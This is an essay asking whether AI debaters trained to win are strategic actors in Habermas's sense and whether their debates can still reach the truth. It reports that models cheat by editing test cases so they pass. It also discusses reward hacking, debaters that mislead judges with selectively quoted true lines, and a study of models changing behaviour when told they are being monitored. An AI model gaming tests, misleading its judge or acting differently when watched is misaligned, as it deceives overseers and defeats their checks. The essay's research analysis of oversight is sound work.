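# Strategic and communicative action in AI debaters trained to win

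## What are strategic and communicative action, and what is AI debate?

The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished two kinds of social action, strategic and communicative, in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). People act strategically when they pursue their own goals by influencing other people's decisions. They act communicatively when they coordinate their actions by reaching an understanding that each of them accepts for reasons. AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two models argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

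The two subjects are connected because AI debaters are rewarded for winning, so training gives them no reason to seek agreement with each other. Habermas held that people who argue seriously must assume they are trying to reach agreement. It is an open question whether two such debaters are arguing in his sense and, if they are not, whether their debate can still lead to the truth.

### Success and understanding

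*On the Pragmatics of Communication* (Habermas, 1998), which reprints the central chapter of the 1981 book, starts from the ordinary picture of a person with a purpose. The person picks an end, chooses means that seem to suit the situation, and considers the side effects. The action succeeds if it brings about the state of the world that the person wanted. An action such as mending a fence is instrumental, and it is judged by how well it follows technical rules. An action is strategic when its success depends on another person who is also making choices, and it is judged by how effectively it influences those choices. Chess moves and threats are examples of strategic action.

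In communicative action, the participants also have their own goals, but they pursue them only if they can coordinate their plans on the basis of a shared view of the situation. They reach that view through speech, when one person makes an offer and the other takes a "yes" or "no" position on it. A mugger can obtain compliance, but Habermas would not call it agreement, because agreement rests on shared convictions, and nobody can impose a conviction on someone else by force or inducement.

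Suppose two people each say "The brakes are new," and both are right. One is lending her car to a colleague, and they are deciding whether he should drive it over a mountain pass. She mentions the brakes so that he can take them into account. If he asks how she knows, she gets the garage bill, and if it shows that the garage replaced only the front brakes, they reconsider the pass. The other person is selling a used car to a stranger. He mentions the brakes to close the sale, and would have talked about the upholstery if that had seemed more likely to work. He may gladly show a bill too, but it matters to him because of its effect on the buyer.

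The words alone do not distinguish the two cases. Habermas still insists that they are different types of action, and that an observer cannot simply choose to describe any action either way. He thinks competent speakers can usually tell, from their own perspective, whether they are influencing someone or coming to an understanding with them. He adds that he wants to describe the general structure of reaching understanding, not people's mental dispositions. These last two points matter when the speaker is a language model.

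The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports critics' complaint that he writes as if anyone acting strategically must be selfish and work alone. A union negotiator is an obvious counterexample, since she bargains hard on other people's behalf and in steady cooperation with them. The complaint seems right, but it matters little here because the distinction between strategic and communicative action depends only on whether someone is trying to influence a decision or reach a shared conviction, not whether they are selfish.

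### What a speaker claims

Habermas holds that anyone who says something to someone else makes three claims that the listener may dispute, which he calls validity claims. The speaker claims that what she says is true, that saying it is right by the norms that apply, and that she sincerely means it. In his example, a professor asks a seminar student for a glass of water. If the student refuses, he can dispute the rightness of the request by saying that professors may not treat students as employees. He can dispute her sincerity by saying that she only wants to make him look bad in front of the others. Or he can dispute something she took to be true by pointing out that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends.

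Critics dispute Habermas's case for exactly three claims. Dorschel observed that people also reject an utterance for its volume or style, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that Habermas's argument for the number begs the question. The exact number hardly matters in a dispute over facts, where truth and sincerity matter most. Heath, another critic, argues that the claim to truth may be the only one of the three that belongs to the meaning of an utterance.

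On this account, a listener accepts a claim because the speaker offers a kind of guarantee, an obligation to give reasons if asked. Habermas contrasts a flight attendant who tells passengers to stop smoking with someone who makes the same demand on no authority but their own will. The attendant can appeal to safety regulations, and a passenger could in principle argue that the regulations are unlawful or unjust. The other speaker can rely only on threats and rewards, which give the listener nothing to argue about.

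Habermas borrowed a second pair of terms, "illocutionary" and "perlocutionary," from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. A speaker's illocutionary aim is to have an utterance understood and accepted as the act it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the example of a remark that it is snowy in Chicago, which can be a warning to drive carefully, a plea to put off a trip, or an answer to a question. A perlocutionary effect is a further effect on the hearer, such as annoyance or gratitude at the warning. Habermas's own example is a woman who tells a friend that she has given notice at her firm. She has achieved her illocutionary aim once the friend understands the statement and accepts it as true. If she also meant to frighten the friend, the fright is a perlocutionary effect, and it depends on circumstances outside the sentence, since another friend might have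 felt relief.

Habermas borrows a test from the philosopher P. F. Strawson for telling the two apart. A speaker can achieve an illocutionary aim only by making it plain, but she generally has to keep a perlocutionary aim to herself. For example, she can say "I hereby assure you that the brakes are new", though it sounds odd, but if she says "I hereby make you trust me so that you will overlook the rust", she defeats her purpose by revealing it.

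Habermas uses these terms to restate the main distinction. In communicative action, all the participants pursue only illocutionary aims. If any of them aims to produce perlocutionary effects on the others, the interaction is strategic. Taken literally, this is too strict, because the woman lending her car also hopes that her colleague gets home safely. Habermas later gave a looser version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers, in which the participants pursue their illocutionary aims without reservation and reach any further goals through them. The lender meets this definition of communicative action, but the seller does not. Even the seller needs the buyer to understand and believe him, which is roughly why Habermas calls the strategic use of language parasitic on the communicative use.

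Strategic action can be open or concealed. It is concealed when one party acts strategically while letting the others believe that everyone is trying to reach an understanding. Habermas calls this manipulation when the speaker does it knowingly, but he also allows that speakers can deceive themselves about it. Strategic action is open when the other side knows the aim. A demand backed by an explicit threat is open, and so is ordinary market dealing, which an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Habermas describes as action in which everyone understands that everyone else is pursuing their own success. A single speaker can do both at once. A car buyer knows that the seller wants a sale, so that aim is open. But if the seller brings up the brakes to keep the buyer from looking underneath the car, that aim is concealed, even if what the seller says about the brakes is true.

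When a listener says "no" and a quick clarification does not help, the parties can stop talking, switch to strategic action, or argue about the disputed claim itself, as Maeve Cooke explains in her introduction to the 1998 collection, which she edited. Habermas calls this last option discourse. The lender and her colleague enter into it, in a small way, when they put the travel plans aside and go through the garage bill line by line to settle what the mechanic did. According to Cooke, people who argue this way cannot help supposing, among other things, that they share the aim of reaching agreement, that only the better argument exerts any force, and that nobody has knowingly suppressed a relevant argument. Habermas knew that real discussions meet these suppositions only approximately, but he held that a person who dropped them altogether would no longer be arguing.

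### How AI debate works

AI debate addresses a practical problem in supervising AI. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. People cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body, and a model can learn these from human ratings. On harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it, because it is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to notice. Raters then reward whatever looks right. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors.

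A current example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is an AI agent that has carried out a whole research project in quantitative social science. No automatic test can certify such work. The paper notes that even in software engineering, where tests exist, models often cheat, for example by editing the test cases so that they always pass.

The idea behind debate is that a second model, as capable as the first, could point out the flaw. Its criticism might be flawed too, so the first model should be able to reply, and so on until the dispute comes down to something a person can judge. In the simplest version, both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. One debater's gain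 is the other's loss, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) writes as *u*₂ = −*u*₁, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two debaters' rewards.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the turns with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns something that would have been easy to miss, and the exchange stays short because it follows a single line of dispute. If Alice answered Bob's first move by proposing Hawaii instead, she should lose for giving up on Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural by the standards of human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. They accept it because they are interested in the end of training,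 when each debater already uses the best arguments there are.

The models improve through self-play, competing against copies of themselves. A stronger attack forces a stronger defence, and the opponent is always about as good as the player. Programs learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level this way. Go also shows why the judge can be weak, because a novice who could never have found the moves can still count the score at the end. In AI debate, the judge's verdict takes the place of the score. Because human time is expensive, the 2018 proposal trains another model to predict human verdicts and replace human judges in most debates. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate. Debate is in that respect mainly a way to produce a reward, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether it gives a weaker judge a better basis for rewarding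 a stronger model.

All of this depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The authors hope that, if the claim holds, two well-trained debaters will both do best by telling the truth.

In 2018 no model could debate well in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. To imitate debaters who reason better than their judge, they used players who had more information than the judge. The two players saw the whole picture, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the players took turns revealing. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had committed to in advance. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With pixels chosen by the opposing players, the right digit won in 88.9% of cases. The players could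 not fake a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick true pixels that gave a false impression, and it did best when it could pass off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The result concerns near-perfect play, because the players did not have to learn anything and instead searched through possible moves using the judge itself.

AI debates in words are now routine. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about little-known technologies before human judges with no expertise in the subject. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges picked the correct statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Accuracy did not improve under consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single model argues for one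 answer without an opponent (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Having an opponent therefore seems to help somewhat, though more than four in ten judges were still wrong after the debate. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose for some and fell for others.

The debaters in that experiment were told to defend a side but were not trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on debaters trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model comes to repeat whatever has earned it reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the ratings, and reward hacking is scoring well without doing the task.) Because verdicts shape their training, these debaters raise the question about Habermas most sharply.

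### The engineer and the crack

In a hypothetical case, an inquiry is investigating whether the engineer in charge of a bridge knew about a crack in it before it opened. The evidence is a file of several thousand pages of inspection reports, emails and meeting minutes. The debaters, two copies of a language model, can read all of it. The judge, a person with no engineering training and one afternoon for the task, sees only the lines the debaters quote and their comments on them. Software checks each quotation against the file, so the debaters cannot invent lines, but they can choose which ones to show, just as the players in the digit game chose their pixels.

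One debater argues that she knew and the other that she did not. The original proposal lets debaters pick their own answers, and they may pick the same one. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, as Carro and colleagues did. Here a coin toss assigns them, so one copy of the model has to defend the false answer.

Suppose the debater on the "knew" side quotes an email that the engineer sent six days before the opening: "I have looked at the photos of the crack." This sounds damning, but the opponent then quotes the next line, which suggests that the photos show the surface of an access road. Both quotations are genuine, but the first, like the seller's remark about the brakes, is a true statement chosen for its effect. The judge sees the next line only because the opponent wants to win.

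The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| What happened | The judge decides | Debater for "she knew" | Debater for "she did not know" | Is the verdict true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knew | She knew | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| She knew | She did not know | −1 | +1 | No |
| She did not know | She knew | +1 | −1 | No |
| She did not know | She did not know | −1 | +1 | Yes |

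The rewards depend on the second column and not the first, so a debater that wins with a false answer gets the same reward as it would have with a true one. The people who set up the debate care about the last column, but no debater's reward depends on it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* also defines the debaters' rewards separately from debate error, which is the distance between the outcome of the debate and the true answer. The designers hope that competition for the verdict will keep that distance small.

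The table also has no row in which both debaters gain. The designers want the truth about the engineer, but training rewards the debaters for winning and not for agreeing. The debater with the false answer would receive a reward of −1 if it found the decisive page in the file, showed it to the judge and conceded, even though Habermas expects this of anyone who takes part in discourse.

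## Is a debater trained to win a strategic actor in Habermas's sense?

A debater trained to win is almost certainly a strategic actor towards its opponent. Whether it is one towards the judge is harder to say. In both cases, someone could object that a language model has no intentions and so cannot act in Habermas's sense at all. Nobody seems to have applied his definition to debaters trained by zero-sum reward, so anyone applying it has to reason from the definition and how the reward works.

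Steinhoff's hostile commentary, *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas* (2009), quotes Habermas's definition of a strategic agent as one that takes into account what at least one other agent with goals will decide (p. 22). In the bridge case, the debater for "she knew" succeeds if the judge votes its way. Whether quoting the email about the crack helps depends on whether the opponent will find the next line and what the judge will make of the two lines together. Training favours quotations that persuade the judge despite the opponent's replies. On the face of it, then, the debater acts strategically towards both the opponent and the judge.

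### Why the debaters have nothing to agree on

In communicative action, people pursue their own goals only if they can harmonise their plans with each other. Debaters with a zero-sum reward have no plans they could harmonise, as a few lines of algebra show.

Suppose the debaters could strike a deal before the judge votes. Without it, the first debater expects a reward of *d* and the second expects −*d*, while the deal would give them *a* and −*a*. The first gains only if *a* > *d*, and the second gains only if −*a* > −*d*, which is the same as *a* < *d*, so the deal cannot help both.

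If the debater for "she did not know" has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects −0.6 and its opponent expects +0.6. A draw worth 0 to each would help the weaker side by as much as it hurt the stronger. Taking turns winning over many debates would not benefit both sides either, because their average rewards would still sum to zero.

Few human conflicts are this pure. Steinhoff (p. 26) imagines police discussing with a kidnapper how to deliver a ransom. The police would be foolish to share their plan to catch him, but they still have something to agree on with him, since both sides want the handover to go smoothly.

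The algebra does not quite prove that the debaters cannot act communicatively, because Habermas does not require that both parties gain from an agreement. The colleague who borrows the car may have to give up his drive over the mountain pass and still accept that the front brakes alone are not enough. A debater could likewise concede because the evidence was against it, but it would lose, and training would make it less likely to concede again. The argument also assumes that the debaters want only the reward. If two copies of a model shared some further goal, they would have something to agree about, possibly to the judge's disadvantage.

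Steinhoff complains on page 24 that Habermas's "condition" is ambiguous. It might mean that people would drop their own goals whenever they could not harmonise their plans. On that reading, nobody has ever acted communicatively, because a waking person always has some goal, even if only to sit still. Or it might mean only that people do harmonise their plans, which is unobjectionable but says little. The debaters fail even this weaker condition, because one plans to get a vote for "she knew" and the other plans to prevent it.

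The debaters still communicate, since each has to understand the other's statements to answer them. Both may also leave it undisputed that the engineer wrote the email, if only because denying it would look bad to the judge. Tuomela (1997), in *Kommunikatives Handeln und kooperative Ziele*, argues that people can communicate without sharing a collective goal. If so, the debaters' understanding of each other is not evidence that they are trying to reach an understanding in Habermas's more demanding sense.

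### What the debater wants from the judge

The judge is not a player in the zero-sum game. She wants to decide the engineer's case correctly, and the debater with the true answer also needs her to, though only to earn the reward. Both can succeed, so the algebra doesn't apply to the two of them.

The argument for calling the debater strategic towards the judge is that its reward depends only on her vote, not on how it won that vote. It gets +1 if she votes for it and −1 if she doesn't. Suppose that a misleading quotation would win 70% of the time and a fair summary of the file 60% of the time. The expected rewards are +0.4 and +0.2, so training favours the misleading quotation. If the percentages were reversed, training would favour the fair summary, and the debater would look scrupulous to the judge. The debater therefore offers good reasons only where they win, like the car seller, who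 would have talked about the upholstery if that had worked better.

Baurmann (1985), criticizing Habermas in *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding*, points out that people who sincerely want to convince someone also choose arguments for their effect. They look for the most relevant and forceful arguments and consider which ones the listener is likely to take in, given her history. If she cannot follow a valid argument, they drop it because it does not work on her. Baurmann asks why the effect of a reasonable argument on a reasonable person should not count as influence in the ordinary causal sense.

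Giving reasons probably should count as a way of causing belief, but reasons still differ from other causes in whether the speaker would count their effect as success. A woman lending her car to a colleague wants him to believe that the brakes are new because the bill shows it. If she found out that he believed it only because he liked her voice, she would have reason to go back to the bill. Training gives a debater no such reason, because it is rewarded for persuading the judge regardless of what persuaded him.

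Judges normally know that both debaters are trying to win, so the general aim is open. But a debater that quotes one line of the email and leaves out the next has a more specific aim that it conceals, because it relies on the judge not seeing why it stopped there.

Dönmez and Falenska's *I understand your perspective* (2025) gives some idea of how a model may win assent when simply asked to persuade. They gave three older models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5) posts on social and political subjects from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their opinion and mark the comments that succeed. They added "You have one chance to change my view" to the posts. Classifiers then scored the replies for nine social signals, such as conveying knowledge, trust, support or similarity.

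Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Trust was one of the rarest signals in human comments that had changed someone's mind. Those comments stood out for conveying knowledge, with odds of doing so 84% higher than for comments that had changed nobody's mind. The odds that a model's reply conveyed knowledge were 47% lower than for the successful human comments. Yet when crowdworkers compared 100 successful human comments with replies from GPT-3.5, the majority judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83 of the 100 pairs. This preference was about the same whether the human comment relied on knowledge or on trust.

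This is weak evidence for the worry that assent can come from something other than reasons. The crowdworkers were guessing about someone else's mind, and the posters never saw the models' replies. There was also no opponent who could have pointed out when a reply offered sympathy but no facts.

Dönmez and Falenska call the nine signals "illocutionary intents" and treat persuasion that uses them as communicative action. But by Habermas's own test, a reply that expresses trust in order to make the reader easier to persuade aims at a perlocutionary effect, so it would be strategic. Habermas would presumably say that they studied strategic action that looks communicative.

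### Can something without intentions act strategically?

The discussion so far has assumed that the debater is an agent with a goal. The philosopher Paolo Monti, who has examined language models from Habermas's standpoint in two articles, denies that these models are communicative agents.

Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, accepts that models author original text, but says that their ability to make validity claims is "structurally derivative", meaning that it depends on claims people made in the training texts. He concludes that models take part in discourse but not in communicative action. This position is awkward if "discourse" is meant in Habermas's strict sense, because he thinks of discourse as communicative action carried on by argument.

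Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, partly revises this view. He calls the models "linguistic machines" that give communicative performances without being communicative agents, for two main reasons. First, a speaker who makes the three validity claims draws on a relation to the physical world, to other people and to her own inner life, and he thinks models have none of these relations. Second, communicative agents can question the rules they act by, but Monti says that if developers ban a word, a chatbot cannot use the word or contest or revise the ban.

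Both reasons apply unevenly to a debater. The claim to truth matters most in the bridge inquiry, and the debater can support it fairly well. It can read the file and quote it as evidence, which is about all a human advocate could do with the same file. Its claim to sincerity is much weaker, because a coin toss decided which answer it would call true. Monti seems to overstate the case about rules, since a model can certainly put an objection to a rule into words. But a debater cannot refuse its assigned side, whereas a barrister who learned that her client's story was false could withdraw.

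*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further than Monti, who limits his verdict to current systems. It argues that meaning and accountability lie only on the human side of such an exchange, and that better technology would not change this because of what taking part in a language game requires. In most training debates the judge is also a model, so on either view no participant could reach an understanding with another.

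Neither view settles whether a model can act *strategically*. Monti describes strategic action as choosing suitable means to a given end, which sounds much less demanding than answering for one's claims. A chess program seems to do this. One could object that the program has no ends of its own and that only the people who built it act. That objection has an odd result for AI debate, because the people who set up the debate want the truth and would be pursuing it through two machines that argue as if they wanted only to win.

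In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) avoid the problem by defining "functional strategic action" as a system's adapting the form of what it says to how others are likely to receive it, whether or not it has any intentions. To try to measure this, they ran 100 sessions in April 2026 in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed for ten rounds whether AI has consciousness. They used five versions of the prompts for 20 sessions each, changing only the information about who was observing.

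The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo recorded how much this rose between the first round and the last. They also recorded the average message length.

| What the prompt said | Rise in word variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
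| The same, without naming the researchers | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The version of the prompt had a statistically significant effect on word variety overall (*F*(4, 94) = 2.79, *p* = .031) and a much clearer effect on length (*F*(4, 95) = 19.55, *p* < .001). Messages for an audience were longer than all the others, but only by about 3%. In pairwise comparisons, word variety differed significantly only between monitoring by university researchers and an audience that was not monitoring (*p* = .034). The difference between monitored and unobserved sessions, which the paper's title is about, could be due to chance.

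Two other details call for caution. The type-token ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so the low figure for the audience version may partly reflect its longer messages. In a second run of four of the versions, three averages were within a tenth of a percentage point of those in the first run, and the fourth was within half a point. This is surprisingly close, because sessions varied so much that two batches of 20 would normally differ by a point or more, but the paper presents it as a sign of reliability.

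Even if the figures are sound, they are weak evidence of strategy. The agents had nothing to win, and there was no judge whose decision they could influence. People who are trying to reach an understanding also speak more formally to a committee than at home. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that the agents took the same philosophical positions at the same level of sophistication in every version, and they acknowledge that word variety does not measure the quality of an argument. Their experiment shows at most that a model's style changes in response to a description of its audience, whereas strategic action requires that the change serve a goal.

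A debater trained to win is a better candidate for their concept than the agents they studied, because its training gives it a goal, or something that works like one. A more direct test would keep the file and the assigned answer fixed and change only the judge. If the debater showed engineering data to a judge who checked figures and alarming phrases to a judge who didn't, and each choice raised its chance of winning, it would be adapting to the judge's decisions as the definition describes.

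A debater trained to win might act strategically without any calculation. Training reinforces whatever won, so the debater may have acquired winning habits without having a plan. A salesman on commission can learn his patter in the same way. Habermas allows that strategic speakers may deceive themselves about what they are doing, so he cannot require conscious calculation, though he does seem to require a subject who can be deceived.

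### Attitudes or structure

In 1985, the philosopher Erling Skjei argued that Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action depends on what speakers have in mind, and that this undermined the theory. Habermas wanted to show that language itself is directed at understanding. If the same words count as communicative or strategic depending on the speaker's private purpose, the difference comes from the speaker and not from language.

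Roman (2016), in *Habermas, lecteur de J. L. Austin*, illustrates Skjei's point with a man who hopes to seduce a woman by promising to help with repairs at her home and then keeping his promise. The promise is real, and only his hidden aim makes it strategic.

Habermas replied that he defined communicative action "purely by structural properties, not by subjective ones". He argued that deception works only because the listener expects sincerity, so the deceiver depends on a structure that exists whatever he intends. Neither Roman nor Steinhoff accepts this. Roman thinks that Habermas has read his own moral ideal into language. Steinhoff, on pages 31 and 32, observes that Habermas's definitions repeatedly mention goals, plans and reservations, all of which are subjective. He adds that the structure cannot be what makes an exchange communicative if it can be in place while one party is deceiving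 the other.

The critics have the stronger case when the actors are people. The choice between the two readings matters more for an AI debater. If attitudes determine whether an action is strategic or communicative, the classification depends on whether the model has any, and a debater without them would be neither. If structure determines it, the debater can be classified without looking inside the model, but the result depends on which structure one considers. The debaters exchange assertions, challenges and reasons, as in discourse, but they are rewarded as in a contest. Habermas meant the structure of speech, so counting the reward scheme as part of the structure extends his idea.

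The extension seems reasonable because the reward, like the man's hidden hope in Roman's example, explains why the speaker says one thing and not another. Unlike a hidden hope, the reward also has the advantage that anyone can look it up. Steinhoff objects on page 32 that if a public structure distinguished the two types of action, no one could fail to notice that the other party was acting strategically. That is roughly the situation in AI debate, where a judge who has read the rules knows what both debaters are trained to do, even if she cannot tell which of their sentences are meant to mislead her.

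### Is communicative action only a way of succeeding?

Steinhoff makes a more radical objection, arguing that communicative action is one kind of strategic action and so Habermas never had two types to distinguish (pp. 20–30). On Habermas's own account, people reach an understanding to coordinate their plans, and they coordinate their plans to achieve their goals. The definition of strategic action requires only a goal and attention to what others will decide. Communicative action meets that definition and adds a further condition. Steinhoff compares this to defining an elephant and then a consensus-oriented elephant, which would still be an elephant.

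He also denies that the two types differ in selfishness. On pages 28 and 29, he describes ten prisoners who must choose one of themselves to die, or five will be killed. One gets himself chosen by falsely claiming to be mortally ill, so he acts strategically but not selfishly. On page 30, two brothers sincerely agree to murder their sleeping aunt and coordinate the killing by giving each other honest instructions, so they act communicatively by Habermas's definition.

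If Steinhoff is right, a trained debater is certainly a strategic actor, but so is the woman lending her car, so the label is not very informative. The two would still differ, whatever we called the difference. Steinhoff accepts (p. 34) that unreserved speech involves the will to reach an understanding. The lender has that will, but nothing in the debater's reward would produce it.

Habermas had two replies. In reply to Baurmann, he said that one cannot define the aim of reaching understanding without mentioning language (quoted in Steinhoff, page 25). He later contrasted such aims with ordinary purposes, which consist in causing some state of affairs in the world and can be specified without mentioning the means (pages 36 and 37). Steinhoff finds this arbitrary. On page 38 he invents "illoculinary" goals for cooks, who want this very act of cooking to lead to a certain meal, and notes that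 one cannot define those goals without mentioning cooking. The parody is effective against Habermas's general claim, but the debater's goal is an ordinary purpose even by Habermas's standard. One can specify a recorded vote for "she knew" without mentioning the debate, and the debater would get the same reward if a bribe produced the vote.

The other reply, which Steinhoff discusses on pages 33 and 34, is that speaking in order to reach an understanding interrupts the pursuit of success. While people talk, they must stop treating each other as objects to be influenced and address each other as partners. Steinhoff answers that a man who puts down a picture to look for a hammer has not interrupted his plan to hang the picture, because looking for the hammer is part of the plan. This seems a little too quick for human beings, who sometimes start a conversation to get their way and end it wanting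 something else. A debater's reward does not allow for such a change, because every statement counts towards the verdict and a debater that was itself persuaded halfway through would lose.

Baurmann makes a milder form of the objection, which fits AI debate better. He distinguishes two senses of acting rationally towards an end. An "aim-fixated" agent chooses whatever best achieves one isolated aim, while a fully rational agent considers everything it values, including side effects. In his example, a man builds a smaller house than he needs because a bigger one would damage the environment. He is still pursuing an end efficiently, but the end is a house that does no ecological harm. Similarly, someone who wants a neighbour's help with the building may also want to stay on good terms with him, and honest persuasion can then be the best means available. Baurmann concludes that Habermas's opposition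 between the two types of action holds only if success-oriented action means aim-fixated action.

Zero-sum reward for a verdict is aim-fixated in this sense. If the judge ends up with a false belief about the engineer, that is a side effect that does not change the reward. The debater may have other aims, since a language model has usually had other training before it learns to debate, and some of that training may have favoured honesty. But training to win does not strengthen those aims and may weaken them. So even if Baurmann is right that human beings can be strategic and communicative at once, this reward pushes a debater towards the one case in which he thinks Habermas's opposition holds.

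His house-builder also suggests a remedy, which is to describe the aim more fully and reward a debater for winning *without leaving the judge with a false impression*. But someone would have to recognise the false impression to penalise it, and a judge who could reliably do that would have little need for the debate.

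## Does Habermas think people who argue to win can take part in a search for truth?

Habermas came to think that people who argue to win can take part in a search for truth, at least in a courtroom, though at first he thought they couldn't. He never objected to competition in argument, but he expected the competitors to want their dispute to end in agreement, and lawyers don't want that. Courts are therefore a hard case for his theory, and the closest human parallel to two AI debaters in front of a judge.

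### Argument as a competition

Habermas looked at argument as a product, a procedure and a process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry matches these loosely with the traditional subjects of logic, dialectic and rhetoric. The product is the set of reasons someone gives for a conclusion. In the bridge case, it might be the email about the crack, the date on it, and the inference that the engineer knew. Most arguments of this kind make their conclusion likely without proving it, and one more line from the file can overturn that conclusion. Their strength depends on how much relevant information and how many objections people have already considered.

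So nobody can call an argument strong until someone has tried to refute it, and the procedure provides that test. Habermas describes this procedure as a "ritualized competition for the better arguments". Each side has to keep to the issue, answer relevant challenges and meet any burden of proof that falls on it. The debater that answers the email by quoting the next line is following these rules.

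The process is how people treat each other while they argue, including whether everyone with something to say can say it and whether people change their minds because of reasons or pressure. A fierce exchange would be a poor test if someone had bribed one side to hold back its best objection.

*The Rationality of Legal Discourse in Habermas's Discourse Theory* (Feteris, 2003) lists the rules that Habermas took from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy to illustrate the three levels. At the level of the product, speakers may not contradict themselves or use the same expression with different meanings. At the level of the process, everyone able to speak may take part and may question or introduce any assertion. One rule at the level of the procedure is that "every speaker may assert only what he really believes".

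It is a little surprising that the rules of the competition itself require sincerity. Habermas evidently had in mind a contest between people who each believe their own side. The coin toss in the bridge debate prevents this, because if the model has formed any opinion about the engineer from reading the file, one of its two copies has to argue against that opinion.

*Predicaments of Communication, Argument, and Power* (Goodnight, 2003) quotes a later passage in which Habermas calls argument "a cooperative competition for the better argument" and says that the participants share the goal of agreement from the outset. Two historians who disagree about the date of a letter might compete in this way. Each would like to be right, and may enjoy winning, but if one finds a postmark, the other learns something she wanted to know. With a zero-sum reward, the postmark would lower the loser's reward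 by exactly as much as it raised the winner's.

The answer also depends on Habermas's view of truth, which changed. In the early 1970s he explained the truth of a statement as the agreement everyone would reach in an ideal discussion. On that view, people with no interest in agreement could hardly be looking for the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he soon saw difficulties in this theory and later held that the world makes statements true. On the later view, the engineer either knew about the crack or didn't, regardless of what anyone would agree to. A contest that works well could then arrive at the truth even if nobody in it wanted agreement.

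### How Habermas changed his mind about courts

In a published exchange with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in 1971, Habermas treated legal proceedings as strategic action. This is plausible because the defendant wants an acquittal, the plaintiff wants money, and neither has come to court to be persuaded by the other. Feteris (1999) explains in *Habermas' Theory of Communicative Rationality* that Alexy objected to this view, arguing that a trial is a form of rational discussion, although it takes place under restrictions. Habermas accepted this ten years later in *The Theory of Communicative Action*.

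Alexy's reason was that the parties have to argue as if their claims were correct. A lawyer suing over an unpaid bill tells the court that the contract entitles her client to the money. She may privately doubt this, and her client may not care about the contract. But she can't ask for the money while admitting that her client has no right to it, because the court would then have no grounds to rule in her favour. If she argues from the contract, the judge can read the clause and ask the other side about it.

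Alexy concluded that legal argument is a special case of practical discourse, which is Habermas's term for argument about what people ought to do. It is special because statutes, precedents and accepted legal doctrine limit which reasons count. Alexy's *The Special Case Thesis and the Dual Nature of Law* (2018) argues that these limits are necessary for legal certainty but not sufficient, because law also claims to be correct.

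This argument about the lawyer seems weaker than it looks, because someone who has to argue as if she were right may be pretending. The used-car seller also talks as if he cared about the buyer's safety. Alexy does show that other people can test what the lawyer says as an argument, whatever she thinks of it, and that may be all a court needs from her.

Habermas seems to have ended up close to this position. In *Between Facts and Norms*, his 1992 book on law and democracy, he accepted that the parties to a trial may have strategic motives. He thought it enough that their contributions help the judge, from her own perspective, to reach an impartial judgment. Feteris explains that the rules of procedure limit how far the parties may treat the law strategically and protect a space in which reasons can decide the matter. Habermas names four safeguards of the judge's impartiality: her role as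 a neutral arbiter, the principle of hearing both sides, the rules on the burden of proof, and her obligation to justify her decision.

By then Habermas had turned against the special case thesis. He thought it made legal argument a branch of moral argument, whereas a legal decision also has to fit the existing law and the aims of a particular community. He also thought it put the rightness of legal decisions in doubt, because Alexy made the rationality of a judgment depend on how rational the legislation was. Alexy answered that he had never meant moral argument alone, and La Torre (2020), in *Preface to a Debate*, accordingly describes the thesis as about "general practical discourse". This disagreement matters little for the bridge inquiry, which concerns what one person knew. Both men allow that people can contribute to a rational discussion while trying to win it.

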